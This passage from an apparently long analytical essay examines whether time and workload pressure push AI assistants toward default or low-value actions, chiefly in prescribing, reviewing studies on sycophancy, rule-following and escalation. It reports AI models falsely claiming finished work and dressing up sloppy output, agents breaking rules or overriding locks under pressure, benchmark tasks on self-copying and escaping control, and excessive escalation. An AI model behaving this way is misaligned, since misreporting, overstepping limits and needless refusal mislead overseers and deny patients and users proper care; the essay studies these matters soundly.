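This does not imply that time pressure makes the neglect worse. Suppose, for example, that two qualities matter equally but the evaluation scores only one. With w = r = 1 and g = 0.5, the model gives the scored quality a weight of 1 and the unscored one a weight of 0.5. If e units of effort produce log(1 + e) units of quality, the model divides its effort as follows.

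| Total effort available | Share spent on the unscored quality (ideally 50%) | Value lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 30% | 3% |
| 4 units | 25% | 5% |
| 1 unit | 0% | 15% |

Here, when the budget is tight, the unscored quality goes from getting little effort to getting none, much as a hurried assistant might stop looking for kidney results altogether. But if quality grew with the square root of effort, the unscored quality would get 20% of the effort at every budget. The theorem therefore supports the claim that an assistant would favor checkable work. Whether pressure would strengthen that preference depends on how effort turns into quality, which someone would have to measure.

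Good scoring can also improve the unscored parts of the work. Wang and Huang accept that when the same effort improves several qualities, work on the scored ones also improves the unscored ones. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's equations, the best reward for a measurable task is likewise stronger when doing that task makes the unmeasured one easier. For example, a program can confirm that an assistant opened the record with a kidney result, and an assistant that has the result is better placed to decide.

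Wei's essay points to another remedy, which is to do some of the checking in advance. A programming task becomes easy to grade once someone has written good tests for it. Doctors could likewise agree beforehand which of a thousand renewal requests an assistant should hold back, and a program could then grade the assistant's answers in seconds. This would be expensive, and the doctors' answers might not carry over to new kinds of request.

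Wang and Huang argue that the theorem would still apply to one overall grade, because a single number gives the model too little information about the many qualities behind it. This seems too strong, since a grade that rose exactly with the patient's benefit would reward every quality that contributed to it. In practice, though, nobody has an easy and accurate way to measure that benefit for a five-minute decision about a cold.

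Some researchers already report the expected behavior in other kinds of work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt describes models that stop early, claim to have finished, and make sloppy work look good. He sees this mostly on tasks that are large, difficult, outside ordinary software engineering, or hard for a program to check. These are one researcher's observations, not measured rates. However, an AI-lab employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" responded on the discussion site LessWrong and objected to the post's mood, not its particular claims.

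The last premise concerns who pays for the assistant's time and who benefits from it. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) model a client who hires a contractor to do a task with a language model. The contractor privately chooses the language model and how many tokens to spend, and receives a share of the result's value. Additional tokens improve the result by less and less. They show that the contractor switches language models when its share crosses a threshold. They set the parameters of their economic model using mathematics and general-knowledge tests, and found that learning algorithms playing the client and the contractor settled close to the predicted choices.

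The same reasoning applies to a company that runs a medical assistant, receives a share s of the value and pays c for each minute of computation. It will choose the action with the highest sV − ct, which is the same as choosing the highest V − (c/s)t. The company's price of time is therefore c/s, so halving its share has the same effect as doubling the cost of computation. When a minute costs 0.1 points, the company prefers the explanation if it receives more than a fifth of the value and the antibiotic if it receives less.

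A flat fee for each closed case would be worse, because the company's income would not depend on V. The company would profit most by closing every case as cheaply as possible. Lawsuits, regulators and the loss of customers would restrain it, but mainly where someone could show that a decision had caused harm. The harm from an unnecessary antibiotic is hard to trace.

### No: a model's time is cheap

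The opposing argument is that doctors cut corners for reasons that mostly do not apply to software. Models do not tire, many copies can work at once, computation keeps getting cheaper, and safety training favors caution and escalation. This case too is pieced together from separate arguments, and it rests mainly on the premises about parallel copies and cost.

A doctor's time is scarce when the waiting room is full, because each extra minute comes out of someone else's visit. If 200 renewal requests take three minutes each, one doctor needs ten hours. Two hundred copies of an assistant could finish in three minutes, using about as much computation as one copy working through the list. No request has to wait for another, so the assistant can take longer over a difficult one without taking time from other patients.

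Running copies in parallel removes the queue, but each copy still costs money to run, so the falling cost of computation also matters. If the two together brought λ down from 0.5 to 0.05, the explanation would score 6.4 against the antibiotic's 3.7, and even a large error in the estimated values would not change the choice. Wei Dai, commenting on Christiano's essay, makes a related point about whole economies, which is that AIs could benefit more from large scale than people do because they could become clones of one another and avoid coordination costs.

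Cheaper computation does not guarantee that each case gets more of it, because an operator could keep the savings or use them to take on more patients. A defender of this view can reply that a clinic receives a limited number of requests. Once the assistant has handled them all, extra computation is only useful for handling them better, and if that costs a cent per request, even a modest benefit to the operator would justify it.

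A more serious difficulty is that computation is not the only scarce resource. Copies cannot draw blood, and they cannot make a patient answer a message sooner. Escalation takes up a doctor's time, and 200 copies can send cases to the same doctor faster than the doctor can read them. Machine time and human time therefore need separate prices:

V − (price of machine time × machine time) − (price of human time × human time).

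More computation reduces only the machine's share of the workload. Renewing a prescription takes almost no human time, while ordering a test, questioning the patient or calling in a doctor takes more. An assistant with unlimited computation could still default to the renewal because it takes less of other people's time.

Computation can partly replace human effort, though. An assistant with time to spare could search a second clinic's records for the missing kidney result before asking anyone, or prepare a summary that lets a doctor decide in 20 seconds instead of three minutes. Whether this is enough depends on how often the missing information is already somewhere the software can reach.

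Models do not tire as doctors do, but their work can still get worse over long tasks. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, extended a travel-planning task beyond 50 steps and found that agents satisfied fewer of its constraints. A clinic can avoid much of this decline by starting a fresh copy of the model for each request, which it cannot do with a doctor. This part of the argument therefore still holds, provided that the operator uses fresh copies rather than running the whole morning's list through one long session.

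One argument assumes that safety training has taught models to refuse dangerous requests, admit uncertainty and pass medical decisions to professionals. If these habits are strong, a model with too little time to investigate will decline to act, and wrong default actions will not increase.

Caution of this kind seems uneven. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed language models for unnecessary care. The models gave in to 44.0% of requests for CT scans but only 27.2% of requests for opioids, and the gap persisted across model families and persuasion styles. *SycoEval-EM* suggests that models give more weight to immediate harms, such as an overdose, than to delayed and uncertain ones, such as those from radiation or from a chance finding that leads to further tests. The pressure came from patients, not time limits. Still, an antibiotic for a cold resembles the scan more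 than the opioid, since its harm is small, delayed and falls partly on other people. Training models to avoid obvious danger could do little to reduce this sort of low-value care.

Evidence from outside medicine also challenges the claim that more time brings more careful work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions, a 120-hour deadline that they later extended by 24 hours, and a budget that experts on each question considered sufficient. In earlier trials, agents had settled on an approach too soon, so the researchers told the agents to explore for a minimum time before writing.

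One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, when its first quick tests gave some positive results. It used just over a third of its token budget. The other rejected its initial ideas after weak experiments and used about 40%. Experts who had written papers on the same two questions rejected both agents' papers.

The agents also responded to criticism in the easiest way. They answered objections to the basic soundness of the research by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of reconsidering the data or methods. Their automated reviewer never accepted the work in about 15 rounds of revision. Most of their budgets were unspent, so time pressure is a poor explanation for this behavior.

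This evidence is the hardest to reconcile with the "no" answer, but it comes from only five runs, including the pilots and a check with a different model, and research papers are very different from prescription requests. The researchers disagreed about whether the cause was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or sticking to early conclusions. They found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results. Both agents dropped attractive claims that their experiments failed to support, which one would not expect from a system that only produces work that looks finished.

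### It depends: whatever closes the case

The remaining answer is that AI assistants might do whatever ends a case fastest, as hurried doctors tend to. The same model might then approve too much in one clinic, refuse too much in another and escalate too much in a third, depending on which action is fastest there. This answer is also a reconstruction, and it extends the clinical evidence to AI.

In the antibiotic example, small changes to the workflow can produce all of these results. We can see this by valuing time at 0.55, just above the point at which the antibiotic overtakes the explanation, and changing the options one at a time.

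| Workflow | Highest-scoring action | Score | Score of explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original two options | Antibiotic | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Add a one-minute handover to a doctor, with a value of 2 | Handover | 1.45 | 0.4 |
| Add a one-minute standard refusal, with a value of 3 | Refusal | 2.45 | 0.4 |
| Require a form that adds four minutes to the antibiotic | Explaining | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In every row, explaining would be best if time had no weight. With the handover available, explaining is best up to a weight of about 0.45 and handing over is best after that, so prescribing the antibiotic is never best. Adding the handover button would remove the overprescribing but leave a doctor with a growing pile of cases about colds.

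The workflow's description of a case also affects what counts as closing it. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of patient-facing health assistants, found that nearly all of them gave acceptable help. Their main shortcoming was completing the immediate request without checking it against the patient's medicines, other illnesses or past care. This was most pronounced on administrative tasks, where the medical history seemed irrelevant. The most advanced models went beyond the request several times more often than the weakest ones. A prescription renewal can look administrative, so an assistant might check less when the task is labelled "process refill" than when it is labelled "decide whether this drug is still safe".

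An obvious objection to this answer is that it can explain any result. If the default is whatever closes a case with the least work, someone can call anything a hurried assistant did the default. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure beforehand the tool calls, tokens or waiting time each option requires. They could then swap the requirements, so that ordering the blood test took one step and renewing took six. If the workflow answer is right, the effect of pressure would reverse. If the assistant still renewed more often when hurried, the answer would be wrong, at least for that assistant.

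It is also unclear whether models prefer fewer steps. A doctor feels the difference between one click and six, but a model has no reason to prefer the shorter route unless its training or instructions give it one. A defender could reply that developers have commercial reasons to train models to be economical, and that any token limit makes long routes riskier because the model may run out before finishing. Both would give the model a reason to save steps, though perhaps a stronger one for some kinds of step than for others.

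Workflow cannot be the whole explanation either. In *SycoEval-EM*, models agreed to scans much more often than to opioids, though agreeing to either presumably took about as many words. The most defensible version of this answer is therefore that training may determine how readily an assistant approves scans or opioids when it has plenty of time, while the workflow determines which way those decisions move as time gets shorter.

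### Facts that would decide between them

The three answers make different predictions about four matters that researchers can observe.

| Point of fact | Yes | No | Depends on the workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to pressure | Wrong default actions increase in most settings | They stay level, or fall as the assistant asks and escalates more | The cheapest way of closing the case increases, whichever it is |
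| Lean without pressure | Toward actions that are easy to check | None, or toward caution | Differs with the options and the wording of the task |
| Effect of training | Rewards for short or checkable solutions weaken judgment | Safety training outweighs those rewards | Training teaches economy, and the workflow gives it a direction |
| Behavior in use | Approvals rise when operators tighten their targets | Operators add copies, and decisions barely change | Approvals, refusals or handovers rise in different systems |

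How agents respond to pressure could depend a lot on the model. Jiang and Tang gave agents simulated tasks in which following the rules got in the way of the goal. Under high pressure, the share of rules that GPT-4o followed fell from 71% to 55%, while its success at the goal rose from 61% to 69%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also followed fewer rules, but its success fell from 66% to 59%. GPT-4o seems to have shifted toward getting the task done, while Gemini seems to have made more errors in general. Both models are now old, and the pressure came from urgent requests and blocked options rather than a time limit.

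If an assistant favors easily automated actions even without pressure, that would count against the "no" answer but would not establish the hypothesis. It would also need a different remedy. If a clinic's assistant grants renewals too readily only when hurried, a larger token budget may be all it needs. If it does so even with unlimited time, a larger budget won't help, and the developer has to change what the training rewards.

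## Do models choose differently when time is short?

The closest thing to a direct test is a survey about preventive care. Avnat, Yanko and colleagues (2026), in *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models*, gave seven models the questions that 137 primary care doctors had answered in 2017. Each respondent considered two patients, once in a 40-minute visit and once in a 20-minute visit for a minor illness that left five minutes for prevention.

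### Five minutes for prevention

Both patients smoked and had obesity and high blood pressure. The 50-year-old woman also had poorly controlled diabetes, and the 45-year-old man also had high cholesterol. Respondents rated 13 services for the woman and 12 for the man, such as cancer screening, lowering blood pressure, quitting smoking and eating a healthy diet. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not discuss at this visit) to 5 (definitely discuss). American guidelines recommended every service, so none was low-value care, and the survey tested which valuable services a hurried respondent would leave out.

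Each model answered as 137 simulated doctors, with the same mix of ages, experience and types of practice as the real group. Avnat and colleagues counted a service as chosen if the respondent rated it 4 or 5. They measured how many services respondents chose and how much the ratings of each service varied between respondents. They also calculated the average years of life the patient would be expected to gain per chosen service. The first four rows of the table are medians across the seven models and the real doctors.

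| Measure | 40-minute visit | Five minutes for prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Services chosen for the woman (of 13) | 11.5 | 4 |
| Services chosen for the man (of 12) | 9 | 4 |
| Life-years per chosen service, woman | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Life-years per chosen service, man | 1.33 | 1.76 |
| Spread of models' ratings, woman | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Spread of models' ratings, man | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Spread of doctors' ratings, woman | 0.77 | 1.39 |
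| Spread of doctors' ratings, man | 0.86 | 1.33 |

Models and doctors both became more selective and less consistent in the short visits. The models cut further than the doctors, who still chose about six services for the woman and five for the man. The doctors' ratings spread out much more than the models' did, but the doctors' spread measures disagreement between 137 people, while a model's spread measures how much its answers vary when it plays 137 people.

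The rise in life-years per chosen service comes mostly from dropping the least valuable services, which raises the average of any list. Multiplying the medians suggests that the total expected gain fell by about half, from roughly 12.7 to 5.7 years for the woman and from 12.0 to 7.0 for the man. Respondents knew that the remaining services could wait for a follow-up visit, so some of this benefit would be delayed rather than lost.

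The models ranked the services much as the doctors did, with an average correlation of 0.83. They differed most from the doctors on contested services, meaning those that between 25% and 75% of the doctors chose. In the short visits, these included advice on diet and exercise for both patients and on weight for the man. On average, 38% of the real doctors chose this advice, compared with 8.8% of the simulated ones. The simulated share varied widely between models.

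| Respondents | Share choosing lifestyle advice in the short visits |
|---|---|
| Real doctors | 38% |
| GPT-5-mini | 29% |
| o4-mini | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% |

Lifestyle advice was not among the contested services in the 40-minute visits, presumably because most doctors made time for it. For the woman, the models agreed with the doctors on every uncontested service in the long visit. So most of the models seem to have recommended talking about diet and exercise in the long visit, but almost never in the five-minute one. This is roughly what the hypothesis predicts, since talking about diet is slow and leaves little to check, while a talk about screening can end in an order.

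### Playing a hurried doctor

There are several reasons to doubt that an AI assistant short of time would behave like this. One is that choosing fewer services may have been right. Nobody can usefully cover 11 subjects in five minutes, and an expert with all day to decide would also have cut the list. To test the hypothesis, the case must stay the same while the pressure on the agent changes. Here the five minutes were part of the patient's visit, so the case and its best answer changed too.

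Dropping the lifestyle advice also did not clearly lead to worse choices. GPT-4.1-mini almost never chose it, but in the short visits its selections had more life-years per service than those of any other model or the doctors. That measure favors short lists, so it does not show whether a few minutes of exercise advice would have helped the patient more. Still, the result means that the 8.8% cannot be read as a rate of mistakes.

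The researchers also told the models to play doctors in May 2017. A model that accurately predicted a busy doctor's answers would give hurried ones even if it had no tendency to hurry when working as itself. Avnat and colleagues suggest something similar, that wording about short visits steers a model towards text resembling decisions made under time pressure.

A second experiment partly removes this problem. The researchers showed the models the doctors' average ratings and asked them to improve on these as experts in preventive care, rather than as particular doctors. When the prompt gave the visit length, the models typically chose about ten services for the woman in the long visit and five in the short one. But the prompt for the short visit also suggested that doctors might have favored a few high-yield services, which is a strong hint about what to do. The models' revisions modestly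 increased life-years per service in the long visits, but led to no gain or a slight loss in the short ones.

The choice of models is another limitation. Five of the seven were "mini" or "flash" versions, which developers make smaller so that they run quickly and cheaply, and all seven date from 2025. The choice was fairly realistic, since operators do use cheap models for high-volume work, but more capable models may choose differently among the services.

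Finally, the experiment did not limit how long a model could work on its answer. The prompt described a doctor who had five minutes, but the model had as much time to consider the short visit as the long one.

### Described, enforced and situational pressure

Throughput pressure can reach a model in three ways, and an experiment on one may reveal little about the others.

- **Described pressure** is text that tells the model time is short. For example, the instructions for a renewal assistant might mention that 200 requests are waiting.
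- **Enforced pressure** is a real limit on the model's work, such as a token budget or a cap on tool calls. It applies whether or not anyone mentions it to the model.
- **Situational pressure** develops during the task, as permitted steps fail or options run out. The laboratory system might time out three times while the button for renewing the prescription still works.

Each kind of pressure could change a decision for a different reason. Described pressure may lead a model to imitate hurried people or to infer that the user values speed. An enforced limit can stop even a careful model from finding the kidney result. Situational pressure changes what the careful options can achieve. The survey of preventive care is relevant only to described pressure.

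### When the permitted route fails

PropensityBench, a test that the data company Scale AI built with the University of Maryland and others, combines situational pressure with described pressure. An agent has a safe tool that keeps failing and a harmful one that works. The 5,874 tasks cover biological and chemical security, hacking, and attempts by an AI system to copy itself or escape control. *Crumbling Under Pressure* (Sehwag and Siegel, 2025) reports that models chose the harmful option in 18.6% of cases without added pressure and 46.9% under pressure.

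Deadlines were one of six kinds of pressure. The others were financial losses, shortages of data or computing resources, offers of more power, threats to shut the agent down or replace it, and weaker oversight. Sehwag and Siegel give no separate figure for deadlines, so the rise of 28 percentage points does not measure the effect of time pressure alone. Even a separate figure could also reflect the seniority of the sender, because the messages came from an automated system at first and from more senior people as the pressure increased, ending with a top executive.

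PropensityBench also differs from the case at issue here because its harmful tool was the only one that worked, whereas a hurried prescriber can usually still take the slower route. A closer medical parallel to the benchmark would be an assistant that cannot reach the laboratory's records and has to renew a prescription without them, hand the request over or leave it unfinished.

Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misuse rose from 12.2% to 47.1% when the harmful tool had an innocent name, such as "use_synthetic_data" instead of "use_fake_data", even though the models were told that both tools had the same harmful consequences. This increase was larger than the average effect of pressure across all the models. The label on a clinic's renewal button could matter in the same way.

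Jiang and Tang, whose agents followed fewer rules under pressure, examined situational pressure more closely. One source of pressure they list is a time limit or step budget too small for all the required checks, as when a renewal agent has only two tool calls. However, their main results compare low with high pressure overall, so they do not show the effect of running out of time alone.

In one example, an agent has to get a traveler to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane. It finds that the fastest train would arrive five hours late. When the request stresses urgency, the agent books a flight as an exception to the rule. Without the urgent wording, it finds the same trains but refuses to book a flight, so the lack of a suitable train was not enough on its own to make it break the rule.

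This doesn't show that the agent was trying to finish quickly, because refusing would have ended the task just as fast as booking a flight. The agent seems to have been trying to reach the goal, which Jiang and Tang's measure of success counts as achieved even if the agent broke a rule to get there. A prescription renewal agent with the same tendency might renew because the patient wants the pills, even if asking for a blood test took no longer.

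The researchers also tried to shield agents from pressure. One call to the model reduced the messages and error logs to a plain summary, and a second call planned the next step from the summary alone. This cut the drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule-following from 22 percentage points to 13, but GPT-4o's drop only fell from 17 points to 15. Asking GPT-4o to check its own plan for violations before acting did not help. Removing the urgent language may therefore protect some agents much more than others.

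Their 1,000 tasks included 50 medical ones with simulated time pressure, but they report no separate result for medicine. They give two medical examples. In the calm one, a parent asks for an antibiotic for a child with a fever and a sore throat, and the agent refuses and suggests a clinic. In the pressured one, the doctor at a snowbound research station is unconscious, a colleague is dying of sepsis, and the agent overrides the lock on the drug cabinet. A careful human might well do the same in both cases. Because the patient and the stakes changed along with the pressure, the examples cannot show that pressure made the agent's judgment worse.

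### Urgent wording with the facts held fixed

*DiscernBench* (Sheshanarayana and Magar, 2026) avoided this problem by changing only the wording. Its 600 situations come from sources such as aviation, shipping and emergency management reports. In each one, an agent receives a request and must comply, refuse or escalate. In one situation, a pilot who has not completed the required night training on a type of aircraft is told to fly passengers in it that night. The neutral version gives just that instruction, while the urgent version adds that the schedule has to be settled now. The pilot should refuse in both versions.

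Eight models answered in three arrangements. In the first, one model decided alone. In the second, a specialist assessed the request and advised the model that made the final decision. In the third, three specialists advised the deciding model, one on policy, one on hidden harm and one on the need for oversight. The results below are averages over the eight models.

| Arrangement | Decisions that changed with urgent wording (range across models) | Accuracy, neutral wording | Accuracy, urgent wording |
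|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 8.1% (5.7–11.7%) | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| One specialist advising | 9.3% (5.3–12.5%) | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Three specialists advising | 15.1% (11.3–19.3%) | 55.9% | 54.5% |

When one model decided alone, urgent wording changed about one in twelve of its decisions but not its accuracy, so about as many decisions went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. If urgency consistently pushed models towards bad decisions, accuracy should have fallen.

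However, flat accuracy does not quite rule out a shift towards complying. A model that became more likely to comply would do better on requests it should grant and worse on the others, and the two effects could cancel out. The rate of changed decisions does not show whether this happened, because it counts every change equally, whether from refusing to complying or from complying to escalating.

Some of the changes are probably random. Language models can give different answers to the same question, and Sheshanarayana and Magar ran each arrangement only once, so there is no second neutral run to show how often decisions change without pressure. Wording that stressed the requester's authority changed 7.9% of the lone models' decisions, and wording that appealed to teamwork changed 9.2%. If much of each rate was chance, that would explain why the three rates are similar.

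The higher rate with three specialists is harder to dismiss, but chance may explain part of it. Each decision depended on at least four model outputs, and on seven when the specialists disagreed and reconsidered, so a random change had more opportunities to affect the result. The specialists had explicit instructions not to let urgency change their assessments unless the facts changed. If the wording did cause the extra changes, those instructions were not enough to prevent them.

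DiscernBench isolates the effect of described pressure better than the other studies here, and the effect it found is small. But even its neutral task is hard for the models tested. The best model was right 73% of the time when deciding alone, compared with 96% for the majority view of three human annotators. The models were also older or smaller, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B.

### When pressure leads to escalation

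Pressure can also make a model more cautious. *GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) contains 1,200 business scenarios in which a company rule conflicts with a company goal. In one example, a disappointed customer has accidentally broken a new product, and the warranty excludes accidents. The model can follow the rule, make an exception or escalate to a superior.

GPT-5 escalated 31.3% of the time without added pressure and between 54% and 72% of the time under the various pressures. People with work experience who answered the same questions responded differently, breaking the rule in 10.9% of cases without pressure and in up to 33.4% with it. Their rate was highest when a superior or colleagues encouraged an exception.

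The five pressures in GAIN are a benefit to the company's strategy, a risk from following the rule, an emotional or ethical appeal, encouragement from people at work, and personal gain. None of them concerns time. A manager who promises to take responsibility for an exception gives the employee a reason to make it, whereas a long queue does not make an exception more justified. GPT-5's response to the manager is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a long queue.

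The result also doesn't clearly support any one of the three answers to the main question. It fits the "no" answer, that models under pressure become more cautious. It also fits the view that models choose whatever closes a case with little effort, because escalating in this test took a single word and no superior had a backlog. But following the rule also took a single word, and GPT-5 had followed it in roughly two-thirds of cases without pressure. Most of the extra escalations must have come from those cases, which suggests that the model was reacting to the content of the pressure and not only trying to save effort.

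More escalation was not necessarily better, because the people who answered agreed so little that Kawarada and colleagues declined to treat any answer as correct. Other models behaved quite differently from GPT-5. GPT-4.1-mini escalated in about 80% of cases even without pressure, while Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 usually broke the rule with or without pressure.

Current models may be harder to push than those in earlier studies. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, Wang (November 2026) tested nine recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, as assistants to an auditor. Each model estimated an account balance from a file whose documents supported only half of management's explanation for a low figure. A senior partner, a colleague or the client's finance chief then disputed the estimate without offering new evidence.

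When the finance chief asked for a lower estimate, which would have made the client's profits look better, the models complied in only 2 of 371 trials. The six GPT-6 and Claude models were more willing to raise their estimates, which was the cautious direction. They did so in 25% of trials when the partner asked for a higher figure, compared with 4% when a message just asked them to confirm or revise. Two models with downloadable weights complied much more often. Gemma 4 lowered its estimate for the partner in all 38 trials, and Qwen3.8 did so in 43 of 48.

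Some messages also hinted at a career benefit for the auditor. When the finance chief mentioned a job opening, the models escalated in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 of 742 when he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. When a partner hinted at promotion, the GPT-6 models escalated in 72% of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Wang points out that professional rules are explicit about job offers from clients but leave more to the auditor's judgment when the hint comes from a superior. Assistants might likewise stick to a written rule that a kidney test must be in date, but differ more from one another when a protocol leaves the decision to their judgment.

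All of this pressure was social, so the study does not test how the same models respond to a shortage of time. It does show that an irrelevant detail in a prompt can change a model's behavior. Qwen3.8 gave way to the partner's plain challenge in about 91% of trials, but in only 42% when the partner also mentioned the date and place of a team meeting. Researchers who test the effect of an urgent sentence therefore need to compare it with an irrelevant sentence as well as with no added sentence.

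Medical evidence on social pressure comes mainly from older models. In *When Correct Beliefs Collapse*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) let models diagnose a case correctly and then challenged them over three turns. By the third turn, GPT-4o had abandoned 96% of its correct diagnoses when a simulated chief of medicine disagreed, and 16% when the user kept asking it to verify the answer. Suggesting that a wrong diagnosis was the safer choice overturned 58%. None of the challenges involved time pressure, but they show that caution can lead a model to accept a wrong answer because it sounds safe.

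None of these results isolates the effect of an enforced limit. Wang's study came closest, since it capped the reasoning of the three models with downloadable weights. Qwen3.8 reached its cap of 8,000 tokens in 41% of its replies to the follow-up messages and then had to answer at once. But each model had only one setting, so the results cannot show whether Qwen3.8 would have kept its position more often with a larger allowance. Experiments on shortened reasoning test this more directly.

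## Do models lean toward acting even when unhurried?

If an assistant orders a scan for every headache, hurried or not, an experiment on time pressure will find no effect, but patients will still get needless scans. So it also matters how often a model wrongly takes the default action when it isn't under time pressure.

This baseline also limits how far pressure can move the model. Suppose pressure doubles the odds that an assistant renews a prescription it should have held back. A 50% error rate would rise to 67%, but a 2% rate would rise only to 3.9%, and a 98% rate only to 99%. An assistant that already renews nearly everything has little room to change except by becoming more careful.

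### The threshold nobody stated

A lean toward acting is not necessarily a fault. A standard rule in medicine, which Pauker and Kassirer published in 1980, is to treat a patient when the probability of disease is higher than

harm / (harm + benefit).

Here harm is what the treatment does to a patient without the disease, and benefit is what it does for a patient who has it. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and a doctor who follows the rule will rightly treat many people who turn out to be well. A model's answer about whether a patient needs treatment depends on an assumed ratio of benefit to harm, and the reader usually doesn't know what that ratio is.

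Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured this hidden assumption in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*. Four models classified 768 women as at high or low risk of developing diabetes. Without being told how bad each kind of error was, the models caught 88% to 98% of the women who went on to develop diabetes, but also called 51% to 72% of the others high-risk. The researchers then told the models how much worse one kind of error was than the other. Increasing the stated severity of an error moved the answers in the right direction for both kinds of error in only 2 of 12 combinations of model and wording.

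These were older models that answered without reasoning first. An operator cannot count on a sentence about the cost of needless tests to correct such models' lean toward acting.

### Admissions, scans and antibiotics

In early medical tests, models leaned strongly toward some actions but not others. Williams, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations*, gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo the history and examination notes from emergency department visits and asked whether to admit the patient, order imaging or prescribe antibiotics. They tested each decision on a sample of 10,000 visits. On a further 1,000 visits with the department's usual mix of patients, they compared the models with a resident physician who read the same notes.

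On average, GPT-4-turbo was 8 percentage points less accurate than the resident, and the researchers called both models overly cautious. The following error rates come from the counts they reported for the simplest prompt.

| Decision | Resident: recommended but not done | GPT-4-turbo: recommended but not done | Resident: done but not recommended | GPT-4-turbo: done but not recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
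| Admission | 10% | 75% | 37% | 0.4% |
| Imaging | 29% | 51% | 16% | 11% |
| Antibiotics | 17% | 14% | 44% | 38% |

GPT-4-turbo would have admitted 75% of the patients whom the hospital sent home. But it recommended slightly fewer unneeded antibiotics than the resident did, and missed fewer of the patients who were given them, so it did not simply favor treatment. The wording of the prompt also mattered. Asking the model to suggest admission only "if absolutely required" reduced that share from 75% to 59%.

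This study used the hospital doctors' own decisions as the standard, so an antibiotic that a doctor gave needlessly counted as correct. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead used the majority vote of three physicians. They asked whether each patient should manage at home, should come in, and should have a test or referral. They scored harm, which includes withholding needed care, separately from overburden, which is recommending unneeded care.

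Most of the five models overburdened the health system more than the physicians did, but they differed widely. When deciding whether patients could manage at home, Qwen2.5-32B recommended less unneeded care than several others but did much more harm under some rewordings of the case. DeepSeek-R1-32B often scored badly on both kinds of error when deciding on visits and tests, which looks more like generally poor judgment than a lean toward acting.

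Overall accuracy can hide a model's tendency to favor one answer. Llama-3.3-70B was right 89.7% of the time, close to the physicians' 90.5%. But most cases had the same correct answer, so always giving that answer would have scored about 84%. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, Llama's accuracy was at most 74% on each decision.

The baseline could also shift when only the style of the message changed. The researchers swapped or removed the patient's gender, or reworded the message to sound more emphatic or less certain. On cases where the physicians' majority verdict stayed the same, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell 13 points and GPT-4o's fell 3.6, while the physicians' accuracy barely changed. The models often made more unneeded recommendations too. A worried patient's way of writing might lead an assistant to order more tests even without time pressure. All five models were at least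 a year old when the study appeared, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models.

*SycoEval-EM* tested 19 models in 75 conversations each with simulated patients who pressed for care they did not need. The models agreed to antibiotics for viral sinusitis in 37.9% of conversations, a rate between those for scans and opioids. Agreement varied widely by model, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini to 100% for Mistral Medium 3.1. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's tactics, all five of which succeeded 35% to 39% of the time.

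A single model's baseline can vary widely between actions. GPT-5 agreed to 52% of the scans but none of the antibiotics or opioids. GPT-5-mini agreed to opioids slightly more often than scans, so greater caution about immediate harms does not explain every model's choices.

Agreeing could not have helped these models finish sooner, because every conversation ran for ten exchanges whatever the model decided. The prompts also included the relevant clinical guidelines, so ignorance of the rules probably doesn't explain why some models gave in.

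### When the model chose more narrowly than the doctors

Antonie, Ionescu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing*, found a lean in the other direction. They compared the antibiotics that doctors prescribed in the first 24 hours of 493 admissions to a Bucharest hospital with a model's recommendations for the same patients. At that stage, doctors often have to choose before the laboratory has identified the germ. The comparison focused on three groups of powerful drugs that hospitals try to keep in reserve.

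| Measure | Doctors | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Used at least one drug from the three groups | 58.6% | 39.6% |
| Used one without a reason that the study's rules accepted | 17.0% | 4.9% |
| Covered the germ later found, in 158 patients with usable results | 61% | 70% |

The last row matters because narrower drugs can miss the infection. They did not miss it more often here, though fewer than a third of patients had usable results, and these patients may not have been typical. The model's prompt also included a summary of local resistance patterns. Antonie and colleagues measured agreement with rules and whether the drugs covered the germs, not whether patients would have recovered faster.

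The study provides a good baseline for choosing between antibiotics, the choice Allen and colleagues expected pressure to distort among English GPs. It reveals much less about whether to prescribe one at all. The researchers included only patients who had received an antibiotic, which ruled out 262 of the admissions they screened. The model advised against antibiotics in 5 of the 493 cases. The researchers did not test it on the 262 excluded admissions, where a lean toward prescribing would have been easiest to see.

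### When nobody names the action

In the studies of emergency visits and triage, the model answered yes or no about a specific action. The results differ when the model has to think of the actions itself. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) adapted 100 cases from written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Panels of physicians rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. The researchers then checked which of these actions appeared in the free-text advice of 20 general models and 4 clinical AI tools.

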